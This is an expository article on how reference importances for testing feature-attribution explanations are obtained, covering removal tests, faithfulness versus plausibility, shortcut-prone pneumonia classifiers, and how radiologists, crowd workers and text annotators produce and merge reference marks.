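# Reference importances for testing feature-attribution explanations: how they are obtained and where they fail

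## What is compared, and what the comparison can show

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts might be the pixels of a chest X-ray, the words of a film review or the genes in a table of measurements. There are many such methods, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 of them into a single framework in *Explaining by Removing*. The methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so anyone who relies on them needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

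One popular test checks the attribution scores against human knowledge. If a radiologist has outlined the diseased part of a lung, a good explanation of a correct diagnosis should presumably give that area high scores. The result is hard to interpret because the explanation is meant to show what the model relied on, which may not be the area the radiologist outlined.

### Scores, reference sets and removal tests

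Attributions can be local or global. A local attribution explains one prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it as a list of numbers e_1, …, e_D, one for each of the D features of the input x, where e_j estimates the importance of feature j for the prediction f(x). For example, if a classifier reads "dull plot but superb acting" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90, a local attribution might give "superb" a score of 0.6, "dull" −0.3 and the other words roughly zero.

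A global attribution scores how much each feature contributes to the model's performance across a whole dataset. The permutation test, an old example, shuffles one column of the data, say blood pressure, among all the patients and measures how much worse the predictions get. If accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, blood pressure gets a score of nine points.

A reference set is the collection of features that an evaluator takes to be truly important and compares with the scores. For the film review it might contain the single word "superb", and for an X-ray every pixel inside the radiologist's outline. The literature often calls it "ground truth", though most reference sets are less reliable than that term implies. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Evaluating XAI*, a University of Washington lecture on explainable AI, list three common human sources: doctors who annotate medical images, non-experts (often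 crowd workers hired online) who annotate ordinary photographs, and the biology literature, from which a researcher can compile a curated list of genes with a known role in a disease. For text, the equivalent is a rationale, meaning the words or passages that an annotator marks as the reason for a label. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some of their layers removed, four annotators selected the spans of text they thought relevant to each task.

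The crudest way to score agreement is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring point falls inside the reference region.

A removal test needs no reference set at all. The tester deletes or replaces some features and measures how the model's output changes. For a set of features S the effect is

f(x) − f(x without S).

Delete "superb" from the review and the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.35. Delete "acting" and it might stay at 0.89. An attribution that ranked "acting" above "superb" would then be wrong about this classifier, whatever a film critic thinks. Two versions of the test are standard for text, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them out. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its own predicted class and R the words that the explanation picks out.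 Then

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted), where higher is better;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept), where lower is better.

Removal tests also have problems. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed input. In *ICE* (2026), a test of explanations for language models, one model's explanations had a win rate of 86.4% when the test deleted words and 42.6% when it replaced them with retrieved text, which changed the verdict from faithful to worse than unfaithful. Still, a removal test measures how the model itself responds, which a reference set cannot do.

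### Two meanings of "truly important"

A feature can be important to the outcome in the world or to a particular model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat these as different notions of ground truth, one about the process that generated the data and the other about the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on something spurious.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), so it cannot affect the model's predictions, but it still carries information about the people because it correlates with the other measurements. They then computed Shapley values, a method from game theory that reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each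 with its average effect on the prediction. The Shapley value for BMI depended on how they filled in the features not yet revealed.

Filling in the hidden features without regard to the revealed ones (the "interventional" way) gave each feature in a linear model a score of β_i(x_i − μ_i), its coefficient times its distance from the average. BMI has no coefficient, so its score was exactly zero. Filling in values that fit the revealed ones (the "observational" way) gave BMI a share of the credit, because knowing someone's BMI changes the waist measurement one expects.

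Neither answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. Using data from a peer-to-peer lender, Chen and colleagues moved applicants' features to their average values one by one, most important first. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the observational one. A cancer biologist, by contrast, wants to know about the genes and cares little about the model. For this case, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it gave credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped.

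There is a global version of the same split. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define two kinds of predictive power for a set of features S:

- model-based power = (error of the model's average prediction) − (error of the model when it sees only S);
- universal power = (error of the best constant guess) − (error of the best possible model that sees only S).

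The two coincide in certain cases where the model is itself optimal. For a worse model they can come apart.

A human reference set records what people believe about importance in the world. The radiologist who draws the outline has usually never seen the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and so how well it matches what they consider good reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Agreement with a human reference set measures plausibility, while a removal test aims to measure faithfulness. Plausibility is an imperfect stand-in for importance in the world because people may have missed something, and a model that has found a legitimate new signal then loses points for it.

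Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should use no human-provided labels. Such labels carry assumptions about what the model *should* do, and wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no account. The review site on explanation metrics run by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classifies human annotations under plausibility for the same reason, and reserves "fidelity", its word for faithfulness, for synthetic data whose design fixes which features matter.

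Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, report some evidence that plausible explanations are mostly faithful too, which would make the distinction matter little in practice, but there are reasons to discount it. They tested six attribution methods on short texts. Two of them, Shapley values and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single prediction), did well on removal tests and also shared over 60% of their top four words with an "expert" ranking. However, the expert was GPT-4, which Lu and Ma had checked against one human researcher. The texts in the two main datasets also averaged only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would overlap with any other four by about half. That is the chance baseline, the agreement expected from an explanation that carries no information, and 60% is not far above it.

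*ICE* found no relationship between overlap with human rationales and the faithfulness score, with correlations below 0.04 in absolute value across roughly 400 examples for each of several language models. The sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 and up, so there may still be a weak link. Lu and Ma also compare methods on average, while *ICE* compares individual examples. A method could be both plausible and faithful overall even if the plausibility of one explanation doesn't indicate whether that explanation is faithful.

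### Sufficient and necessary features

Covert and Lee give a formal account of what an ideal reference set would be. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y given input x, and take an input whose label is almost certain, so that p(y | x) ≈ 1. Split the features into a set S and the rest. The truly important features should then satisfy

p(y | x_S) ≈ 1 (S is sufficient)

p(y | x_rest) ≈ 0 (S is necessary).

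Someone who saw only the cloudy patch of an X-ray would still be nearly sure of pneumonia, and someone who saw everything except the patch would think pneumonia very unlikely. These conditions concern p, which describes the world. The measure in the removal test is also called sufficiency, but it concerns the model's score.

The whole image is always sufficient, so the definition is useful only if S is also small. If both lungs have cloudy patches, either patch alone may be sufficient but neither alone is necessary, so S has to include both. When the remaining features give no evidence for or against the disease, the probability falls to the disease's base rate, not to zero. In a clinic where a third of the films show pneumonia, hiding the patch leaves a probability of about a third, unless healthy-looking tissue elsewhere lowers it.

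Nobody can query p directly. What an attribution method can query is the model, so recovering S from the model takes two assumptions. The first is that the model has learned the truth, f_y(x) = p(y | x), where f_y is the probability the model gives to label y. Covert and Lee call this the implicit goal of training. The second is that the method hides features by averaging over the values they could take given the visible ones. Then

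E[f_y(x_S, X_rest) | x_S] = E[p(y | x_S, X_rest) | x_S] = p(y | x_S).

The first step uses the assumption about the model, and the second uses the law of total probability. Under these conditions, the model's output with features hidden equals the quantity in the definition, and a removal-based method can search for S.

If the model has not learned p, the left-hand side still describes the model correctly, but the search will return the features that are sufficient and necessary *for the model*, which may be very different from S.

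The first assumption also depends on the population, because p does. If a dataset combines X-rays from a hospital with many pneumonia cases and a hospital with few, anything in the image that identifies the hospital predicts the label in that dataset. A model could match p(y | x) perfectly there and still rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used. So the equality has to hold for the population on which the model will be used.

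### Two pneumonia classifiers

Two hypothetical classifiers are trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. At the first hospital, nearly everyone who gets an X-ray has pneumonia, and the technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of each film. At the second, almost nobody has pneumonia and the films have no marker. One classifier learns to detect lung opacity, the cloudy patch that a radiologist looks for, while the other learns to detect the marker. Both are very accurate at these two hospitals.

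Suppose we use the same attribution method to explain both classifiers on 100 pneumonia films from the first hospital, and a radiologist has outlined the opacity on each film. Suppose also that the method is perfect, meaning it always gives the highest score to whatever the classifier uses. With invented numbers, the results look like this.

| | Opacity classifier | Marker classifier |
|---|---|---|
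| Pneumonia score, whole film | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score with the opacity painted over | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Score with the marker painted over | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Highest-scoring point | in the opacity | on the marker |
| Hit rate against the radiologist's outline | 100% | 0% |
| Is the explanation right about the classifier? | yes | yes |

Grading the method by its hit rate would make it look excellent on Monday and worthless on Tuesday, even though the method did not change. The removal tests in the second and third rows show that it was correct both times, so the zero in the second column is due to the classifier.

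Conversely, a broken method that highlights the middle of the lungs regardless of the model would often score a hit on the marker classifier, even though it would be wrong every time. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explaining chest X-ray classifier, describes a similar thought experiment about fractures, in which one heatmap highlights the bones and another highlights the markers that label left and right. A radiologist would find the heatmap on the bones more sensible, but that does not mean the network used the bones.

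The comparison tests the model and the explanation jointly. According to Covert and Lee, a good result requires that the explanation correctly identify what the model depends on, and that the model depend on the correct signals. A low score means that at least one of these probably failed, but it does not show which. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for models that work on graphs, also notes that it is not always clear that the model used the "ground truth" in its decision. Real results have the same ambiguity. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied one heatmap method to two X-ray models and got hit rates of 0.575 and 0.381, while radiologists reached 0.888 against the same outlines.

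The marker classifier only slightly exaggerates a real problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A neural network could identify the hospital from the film more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the pooled films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A network trained to detect pneumonia on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on films from Indiana.

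That drop alone does not prove that the network exploited the hospital, since films can differ between places in many ways. Their follow-up experiment gives better evidence, because it used training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on films from those hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its performance improved on films from those hospitals but not in Indiana. Unlike in the toy case, evidence of the hospital was spread over many regions of the image, and the markers were only one especially strong region. In another case, the models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on films from new hospital systems.

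### Choosing a method or checking a model

People run these comparisons for two purposes, and each has to take a different half of the joint test for granted.

To choose an attribution method, an evaluator holds the model fixed and checks which method agrees best with the reference set. This only makes sense if the model uses the reference features. According to DFKI's review, such comparisons rest on the central assumption that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. The review also repeats a recommendation to score only the cases where the model is both correct and confident. This is sensible because it stops the model's mistakes from counting against the explanation, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the reference features. The marker classifier is correct and confident on all 100 films, so the filter would keep every film and the evaluator would still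 reject a perfect method.

Someone checking a model does the reverse. They hold the method fixed, so they need an independent reason to think it faithful, which a removal test can provide. A hit rate of zero is then a finding about the model rather than a failed explanation, and probably a reason to look at the corners of the films.

There are also uses that don't require separating the model's errors from the explanation's. Covert and Lee mention heatmaps that direct a doctor's attention to part of an image. If the heatmap points at the wrong part, the doctor loses the same time whether the model or the explanation was to blame, so the plain agreement score measures roughly the right thing.

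## Collecting image annotations from doctors and crowd workers

For an image, the reference set is usually a region that someone marked by hand. The organisers have to choose the annotators, what to ask them for, which tool to give them, how many of them will see each image, and how to combine marks that differ. All of these choices affect the region and therefore the score of any heatmap compared with it.

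### Who annotates

Crowd workers are quick and cheap. For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Each worker got $0.40 for marking twelve images, the first two of which were for practice and an attention check. The researchers aimed to pay $10 an hour, which allows about twelve seconds per image. Ten workers marked each of the 1,100 photographs, so a full set of marks for one photograph cost about 40 cents before the website's fees.

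Radiologists take longer than crowd workers to annotate images, and there are far fewer of them. For a small test in *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022), two radiologists had 90 seconds per film to draw a box on each of ten chest X-rays. At that pace, one reader would need about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to annotate the 112,120 films in ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Only 880 of those films, less than 1%, have boxes, according to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026). More recent expert references can be even smaller. *Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images* tests its method on 100 images that four radiologists at one hospital annotated.

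Some projects divide the work between annotators. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight image datasets for testing heatmaps, includes pancreas scans on which a medical student outlined the tumours and a radiologist then corrected the outlines. This saves the radiologist time, but they may keep parts of the student's outlines that they would not have drawn themselves.

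None of these projects had crowd workers and specialists mark the same images, so they don't show how much the two groups' marks would differ, which probably depends on the subject. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, point out that many people might agree on the outline of a cat or a stop sign, while radiologists use discretion in deciding where a disease ends. Radiologists' training also differs between institutions and countries. Crowd workers can judge what a cat looks like as well as anyone, but most people wouldn't know where to look for a collapsed lung. Mohseni and colleagues caution that their marks may not transfer to other tasks or other kinds of user.

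### Marking the object or marking the evidence

Many evaluations of heatmaps use only existing boxes and outlines from ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO, three large photograph collections that researchers use to train and test object detectors. The annotators were asked to mark where the object was, not which parts of the picture they needed to recognise it.

Zhang and colleagues rely on this substitution for three of their eight datasets, the ones covering pets, everyday objects and human actions. For the pets, they argue that someone asked to justify the label "dog" would point at the dog, so the dog's outline can stand in for the explanation. That seems fair, but it treats the tail and the face as equally good evidence. The substitution also fails when the label doesn't refer to an object. Another dataset labels photographs as natural or urban scenes, and there is nothing in a picture of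 "nature" to draw a box around, so the team had to collect 3,052 new marks.

Zhang and colleagues also collected 3,454 new marks for a dataset for classifying photographs as showing a man or a woman. Annotators who have to justify that label may well mark hair or clothing, and a classifier that has learned the same stereotypes would score well for using them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the marks may be biased and that the task may reinforce gender stereotypes.

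Other projects aimed to record which parts of an image people use. Abhishek Das and colleagues built VQA-HAT in 2016 for questions about pictures, such as what someone is holding. According to Mohseni and colleagues, participants saw a blurred image and sharpened regions until they could answer. In ClickMe, a web game by Drew Linsley and colleagues, the player paints over the most informative parts of a photograph while a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone.

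Both designs come close to testing whether the marked region is sufficient, in the sense of Covert and Lee's definition, because someone (or something) has to answer while seeing only part of the image clearly. They don't test whether the region is necessary. A person who has recognised a bicycle from its handlebars has no reason to uncover the wheels, even though the wheels would have identified it just as well. In VQA-HAT, the blurred photograph also still shows roughly what kind of scene it is. Participants can use this context without sharpening it, so the reference leaves it out.

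Mohseni and colleagues used a more direct method, in which workers drew a loop with the mouse around the areas that "explain" the object in the photograph. Each pixel's value in the reference depends on how many of the ten workers included it.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters when context is informative. In a photograph, a small motorboat is crossing a lake, so far away that it is only a few blurry pixels. Its white wake is one of the better clues that it is a boat and not a hut on the far shore. Ten people circle whatever helps them recognise the boat.

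| Part of the photograph | Object outline | Share of the ten people who mark it | Same marks, cut to the object outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the hull | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wake | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A heatmap that peaks on the wake misses the object outline completely, but it falls on an area that six of the ten people marked. If the classifier uses the wake, the heatmap is correct, yet it scores above zero only against the uncut human marks. A heatmap spread evenly over the boat gets a perfect score against the outline, although people relied much more on the bow. Whether a classifier *should* use the wake is a separate question, because a boat in dry dock has no wake.

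The last column is there because Mohseni and colleagues cut every merged mark to the exact outline of the object, to remove background that workers had included through shaky hands. As a result, their reference can't contain any context from around the object, even where all ten workers circled it on purpose.

Their comparison of human marks with object outlines therefore covers only differences within the object. They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and scored each heatmap against both references. Grad-CAM, probably the most common method in this literature, builds a coarse heatmap from one of the last layers of an image network. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896. Workers tended to mark the animals' faces, which the outlines weight no more than any other part.

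Mohseni and colleagues argue that the human marks carry extra information, because the line relating the two scores differs significantly from the line of perfect equality. But noise in the marks could also have flattened the line. Their better evidence comes from 200 other workers, who rated heatmaps from 1 to 10. These ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores against human marks and at 0.27 with the scores against outlines. People's ratings therefore agree more with the scores against human marks, though neither correlation is very strong.

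The ratings also show why an evaluator might prefer a fixed reference to asking people for their opinion. No heatmap in the set was rated below 3, even though some scored under 0.3 against both references. Raters were harder on heatmaps that missed part of the animal than on heatmaps that spilled into the background, which is how a shortcut would appear.

Context can be legitimate evidence in medicine too. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies of models that detect breast cancer or predict its risk. In one study, the heatmaps changed with how far ahead the model was predicting. For cancers up to about a year away, they concentrated on small areas, much as a detector's would. Beyond three years, they reflected general features of the breast, such as its density. A radiologist's box around a lesion is a sensible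 reference for the short-term prediction but makes little sense for the long-term one, because there may not be a lesion yet. Even for detection, Pesapane and colleagues warn that evidence outside the box may contribute to the prediction.

### Boxes, outlines, points and gaze

A box takes only two clicks to draw, but it includes whatever else is in its corners. This hardly matters for a round nodule, but a feeding tube that runs diagonally across the chest may fill only a few percent of its box, so a heatmap can highlight an area well inside the box without touching the tube. An outline avoids this problem but takes much more drawing. A single point on the most typical spot is the quickest to mark but doesn't record size.

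Overlap and hit rate can lead to different conclusions about the same image. Saporta and colleagues show a heatmap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that barely overlaps the radiologists' outline, scoring 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its highest point is inside the outline. In another example, a radiologist's outline has an overlap of 0.682 with the reference, but the representative point falls outside the reference. They recommend reporting both measures, because hit rate can show that two radiologists meant the same finding even when their outlines differ.

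Eye tracking doesn't require doctors to mark the image. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used recordings of five radiologists who each dictated reports on the same 91 chest X-rays. They turned each reading into a heatmap by placing a blurred spot wherever the radiologist's eyes had rested, and gave longer looks more weight.

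Unlike an outline, gaze data show how long a radiologist looked at each area, and they include areas the radiologist checked and found normal. These areas can matter to a diagnosis, since a radiologist rules out a collapsed lung by looking at the lung's edges. But a long look is ambiguous, because the area may have decided the diagnosis or may just have been hard to read.

Gaze also isn't tied to a particular finding, because a radiologist looks for everything at once, while Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each label. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore had to blend the heatmaps for all 14 labels before comparing them with gaze. Blending them equally worked best, which they suggest is because radiologists also search for abnormalities that turn out to be absent.

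To see how well the radiologists agreed, the researchers compared each one's gaze with the average of the other four and found a correlation of 0.632. A mask that covered the lungs and the space between them, and contained no information about the patient's disease, reached 0.637. Radiologists all look at the lungs, so any heatmap that highlights the lungs will resemble their gaze.

The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the films. The corrected score was 0.028 for a radiologist compared with colleagues and 0.029 for the best Grad-CAM heatmaps. They conclude that heatmaps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. That is true on this measure, but both scores are barely above zero, so a heatmap needs very little similarity to match the radiologists. On a second corrected measure, where guessing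 scores 0.5, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the heatmaps 0.529.

Agreement also depended on whether the film was abnormal. The radiologists' corrected correlation was 0.048 on the 74 abnormal films and −0.056 on the 17 normal films. Gaze may be a usable reference for where a visible abnormality is, but these data give little reason to think that one radiologist's gaze on a normal film provides information about that film beyond the average gaze pattern.

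### One reader per film in ChestX-ray14

Most films in ChestX-ray14 have labels but no marked regions. A program extracted the labels from the written reports, so no one checked them against the images. For the subset with marked regions, one radiologist drew each box after seeing the finding the program had extracted. The 984 boxes cover eight of the fourteen findings.

Showing the radiologist the finding saves time and keeps the box tied to the right label. But the box is then not an independent check on that label, and the labels are unreliable. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from this collection and one other, which found that labels marking a finding as present were correct less often than documented, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. A radiologist who reads "infiltration" and sees nothing obvious may box the most suspicious patch on the film. An evaluator can't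 tell such a box from one around a clear case.

A second reader would have exposed some of these cases, but ChestX-ray14 has none. It therefore also lacks a human ceiling, which is the agreement that other human annotators reach with the same reference. If a heatmap method has a hit rate of 50% for some finding, nobody knows whether another radiologist would have reached 60% or 95%. Each finding also has only 79 to 180 boxes, so chance alone moves a score by roughly two to five percentage points, and differences between methods are often about that large.

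### Two groups of readers in CheXlocalize

Saporta and colleagues included a human benchmark for heatmaps in CheXlocalize. Its test set has 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients, taken from Stanford Hospital's CheXpert collection. Two board-certified radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three other board-certified radiologists, working separately, outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point for each. The researchers scored the second group's annotations against the first group's, using the same method as for the heatmaps.

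Both groups knew which findings were present before they started, so, as in ChestX-ray14, their marks show where a finding is but provide little evidence about whether it is there. The labels were better than those in ChestX-ray14 because a panel of radiologists had agreed on them, as Chapagai and colleagues noted when they used the data.

The dataset covers ten findings. Saporta and colleagues left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis. A radiologist can outline an opacity on the film, but diagnosing pneumonia also depends on evidence such as fever and blood tests, so an outline labelled "pneumonia" would be an outline of the opacity.

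They then tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121, a standard network, generally did best, so they compared this combination with the radiologists. They counted only films on which the network had correctly detected the finding. On average over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' (in relative terms, with a 95% interval from 15.0% to 43.2%), and its overlap was 26.6% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 65.9% lower. The heatmaps did worst on small findings and findings with complicated shapes.

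The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hit rate for them was only 0.357. Perhaps the network detects devices from something else in the X-ray. Saporta and colleagues suggest that poor localisation in general may arise because Grad-CAM computes its heatmap on a 14 by 14 grid and then stretches it over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers a square more than 140 pixels wide, far wider than most tubes. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

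These results are from 2022, but researchers still use the outlines. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5 which finding was present and asked it to choose the grid cell where the finding was most prominent. Averaged over nine findings, GPT-5 chose correctly 49.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the older network with Grad-CAM, 80.1% for the radiologists and 11.9% for random choice. This uses the reference differently, because it tests whether GPT-5 can find an abnormality on request and doesn't show what GPT-5 would have relied on for a diagnosis.

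The radiologists' 80.1% is lower than the 0.888 that Chapagai and colleagues report for radiologists on films from the same collection. Part of the difference is probably because Chapagai and colleagues pooled 520 individual findings, which gives common findings more weight than an average over finding types does. The human ceiling therefore depends on the averaging method, and a fair comparison has to average the heatmaps' scores in the same way.

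### How far radiologists disagree

The highest average overlap between the two groups in CheXlocalize was a moderate 0.720, for an enlarged heart, which is among the easiest things to locate on a chest X-ray. The groups agreed much better on where to point, with a hit rate above 0.9 for four of the ten findings, including the enlarged heart and pneumothorax (air around the lung).

Some of the disagreement is systematic. Qiu compared 1,294 pairs of outlines and found that the second group drew smaller ones. Their typical outline had 68% of the area of the reference outline for the same finding, and their outline was larger in only 15% of pairs. If an outline of that typical size lies entirely inside the reference outline, the overlap is at most 0.68, although the two radiologists may agree completely about what they are looking at.

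Both groups had the same instructions, so the wording of the task doesn't explain the difference. The two reference radiologists had 18 and 27 years of experience. The three in the second group were certified in Vietnam and had 9, 10 and 18 years. The difference could come from experience, training or just the habits of these five individuals.

The difference in size affects what the ceiling means. Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists did on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), by 56.1% for consolidation. A coarse heatmap is unlikely to locate consolidation better than a specialist, but heatmap regions also tended to be larger than radiologists' outlines, and a large reference may favor a large heatmap over a tight outline in the right place. This is a guess, though Qiu found a related effect by swapping the roles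 of the two groups. In one test, the radiologists' boxes did better than displaced copies of those boxes on seven of eight findings with the original roles, but on only four of eight with the roles swapped.

Very high agreement deserves some suspicion for the same reason. *Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images* reports an average overlap of 0.890 between its heatmaps and the regions marked by its four radiologists. The images differ from those in CheXlocalize and may be easier, but 0.890 is far above any overlap between two groups of radiologists there, so a reader would want to know how independently the four worked.

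### Merging the marks

When several people mark the same image, the evaluator usually needs to merge their marks into one region. The simplest rules are to keep everything that anyone marked (the union) or only what everyone marked (the intersection). In CheXlocalize, the typical outline covers 19.4% of the image in the reference group and 11.5% in the second group. If the smaller outline lies inside the larger, a randomly placed peak would hit the union about 1.7 times as often as the intersection.

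When annotators disagree, a vote is the obvious compromise. For lung nodules in CT scans, Zhang and colleagues combined outlines from up to four radiologists and kept the areas that at least half of them had marked. The result depends on who counts as a voter. If one radiologist outlines a nodule and three others see the scan but mark nothing, the nodule has 25% support when all four count, but 100% when only those who drew an outline do.

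More elaborate rules give some annotators more weight. *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* compares heatmaps with a consensus from STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates the true region and each annotator's reliability together. This helps when one annotator is careless. But STAPLE has no independent record of the true region, so it estimates reliability largely from agreement with the other annotators. A radiologist who regularly sees something the others miss will therefore look unreliable.

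An evaluator can also keep the disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it. Mohseni and colleagues store graded marks, so an area that two of ten workers chose still gets some weight. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues average the gaze maps of four radiologists, which has a similar effect. Under a majority vote, an area that only one of four radiologists marks drops out of the reference, whether that radiologist made a mistake or the other three missed something real.

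## Collecting marked-up text from annotators

The annotator reads a passage, labels it and highlights the words that justify the label. Highlighting adds less work than one might expect, because someone who has just decided that a review is negative has already found some reasons. But the annotator also has to decide how many of those reasons to mark, which depends heavily on the instructions.

### Rationales for movie reviews

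The movie-review rationales that researchers still use come from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko wanted to train classifiers on fewer examples, not to test explanations. A negative label doesn't show which of a review's several hundred words made it negative, and highlighted phrases help identify them.

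The dataset contained 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. Annotators were instructed to highlight the most important phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. They had to mark enough for "convincing support", but didn't need to mark everything and could skim the plot summary.

One of the researchers, who knew the correct labels, marked 1,800 reviews and highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases per review. Most of this reference therefore reflects one person's judgement. To see how much other people would differ, two of the researchers and two paid students marked the same 100 reviews. Two phrases counted as a match if they overlapped at all.

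One student marked 5.0 phrases per review and the other 10.1, although both had the same guidelines. The second student marked text overlapping with 69.6% of the first student's phrases, but the first marked text overlapping with only 42.3% of the second's. The students seem to have differed more in thoroughness than in taste, since 91.4% of the first student's phrases overlapped with a phrase from at least one of the other three annotators.

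But some of the disagreement was about meaning. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise. Another, who thought the review was negative, highlighted part of the same sentence as criticism.

For each marked phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained the classifier to predict the label less confidently on the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that later attempts to train models on rationales have had mixed results.

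### ERASER, e-SNLI and HateXplain

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human rationales into a common format so that researchers could test explanations on all of them. It also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well annotators agreed on which words to mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Annotators per text | Texts compared | Kappa |
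|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 2 | 96 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage yes or no? | 3 | 199 | 0.62 |
| FEVER | Does the source support or refute a claim? | 2 | 24 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is an answer true, given a passage? | 2 | 99 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which answer to a common-sense question is right? | 2 | 100 | 0.62 |
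| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 9,807 | 0.74 |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 1 | none | not measured |

These numbers probably overstate the agreement. For the movie reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they measure each annotator's agreement with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own marks. The movie reviews had only two annotators, so presumably the vote kept only words that both had marked. Each annotator's marks then automatically contain nearly all the kept words (98.9% on average). But only 69.3% of the words an annotator marked were kept, so the two agreed with each other less than the kappa suggests. The high value for FEVER comes from only 24 documents, and its annotators chose whole sentences, so they couldn't disagree about where a phrase starts.

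The need for expertise also limits how many people can mark each text. The articles in Evidence Inference describe medical trials and are nearly 5,000 words long. Only one medical professional read each article, taking 31 minutes at an average cost of $13. DeYoung and colleagues expect that these annotators would agree well because of their training, but have no second set of marks to check this.

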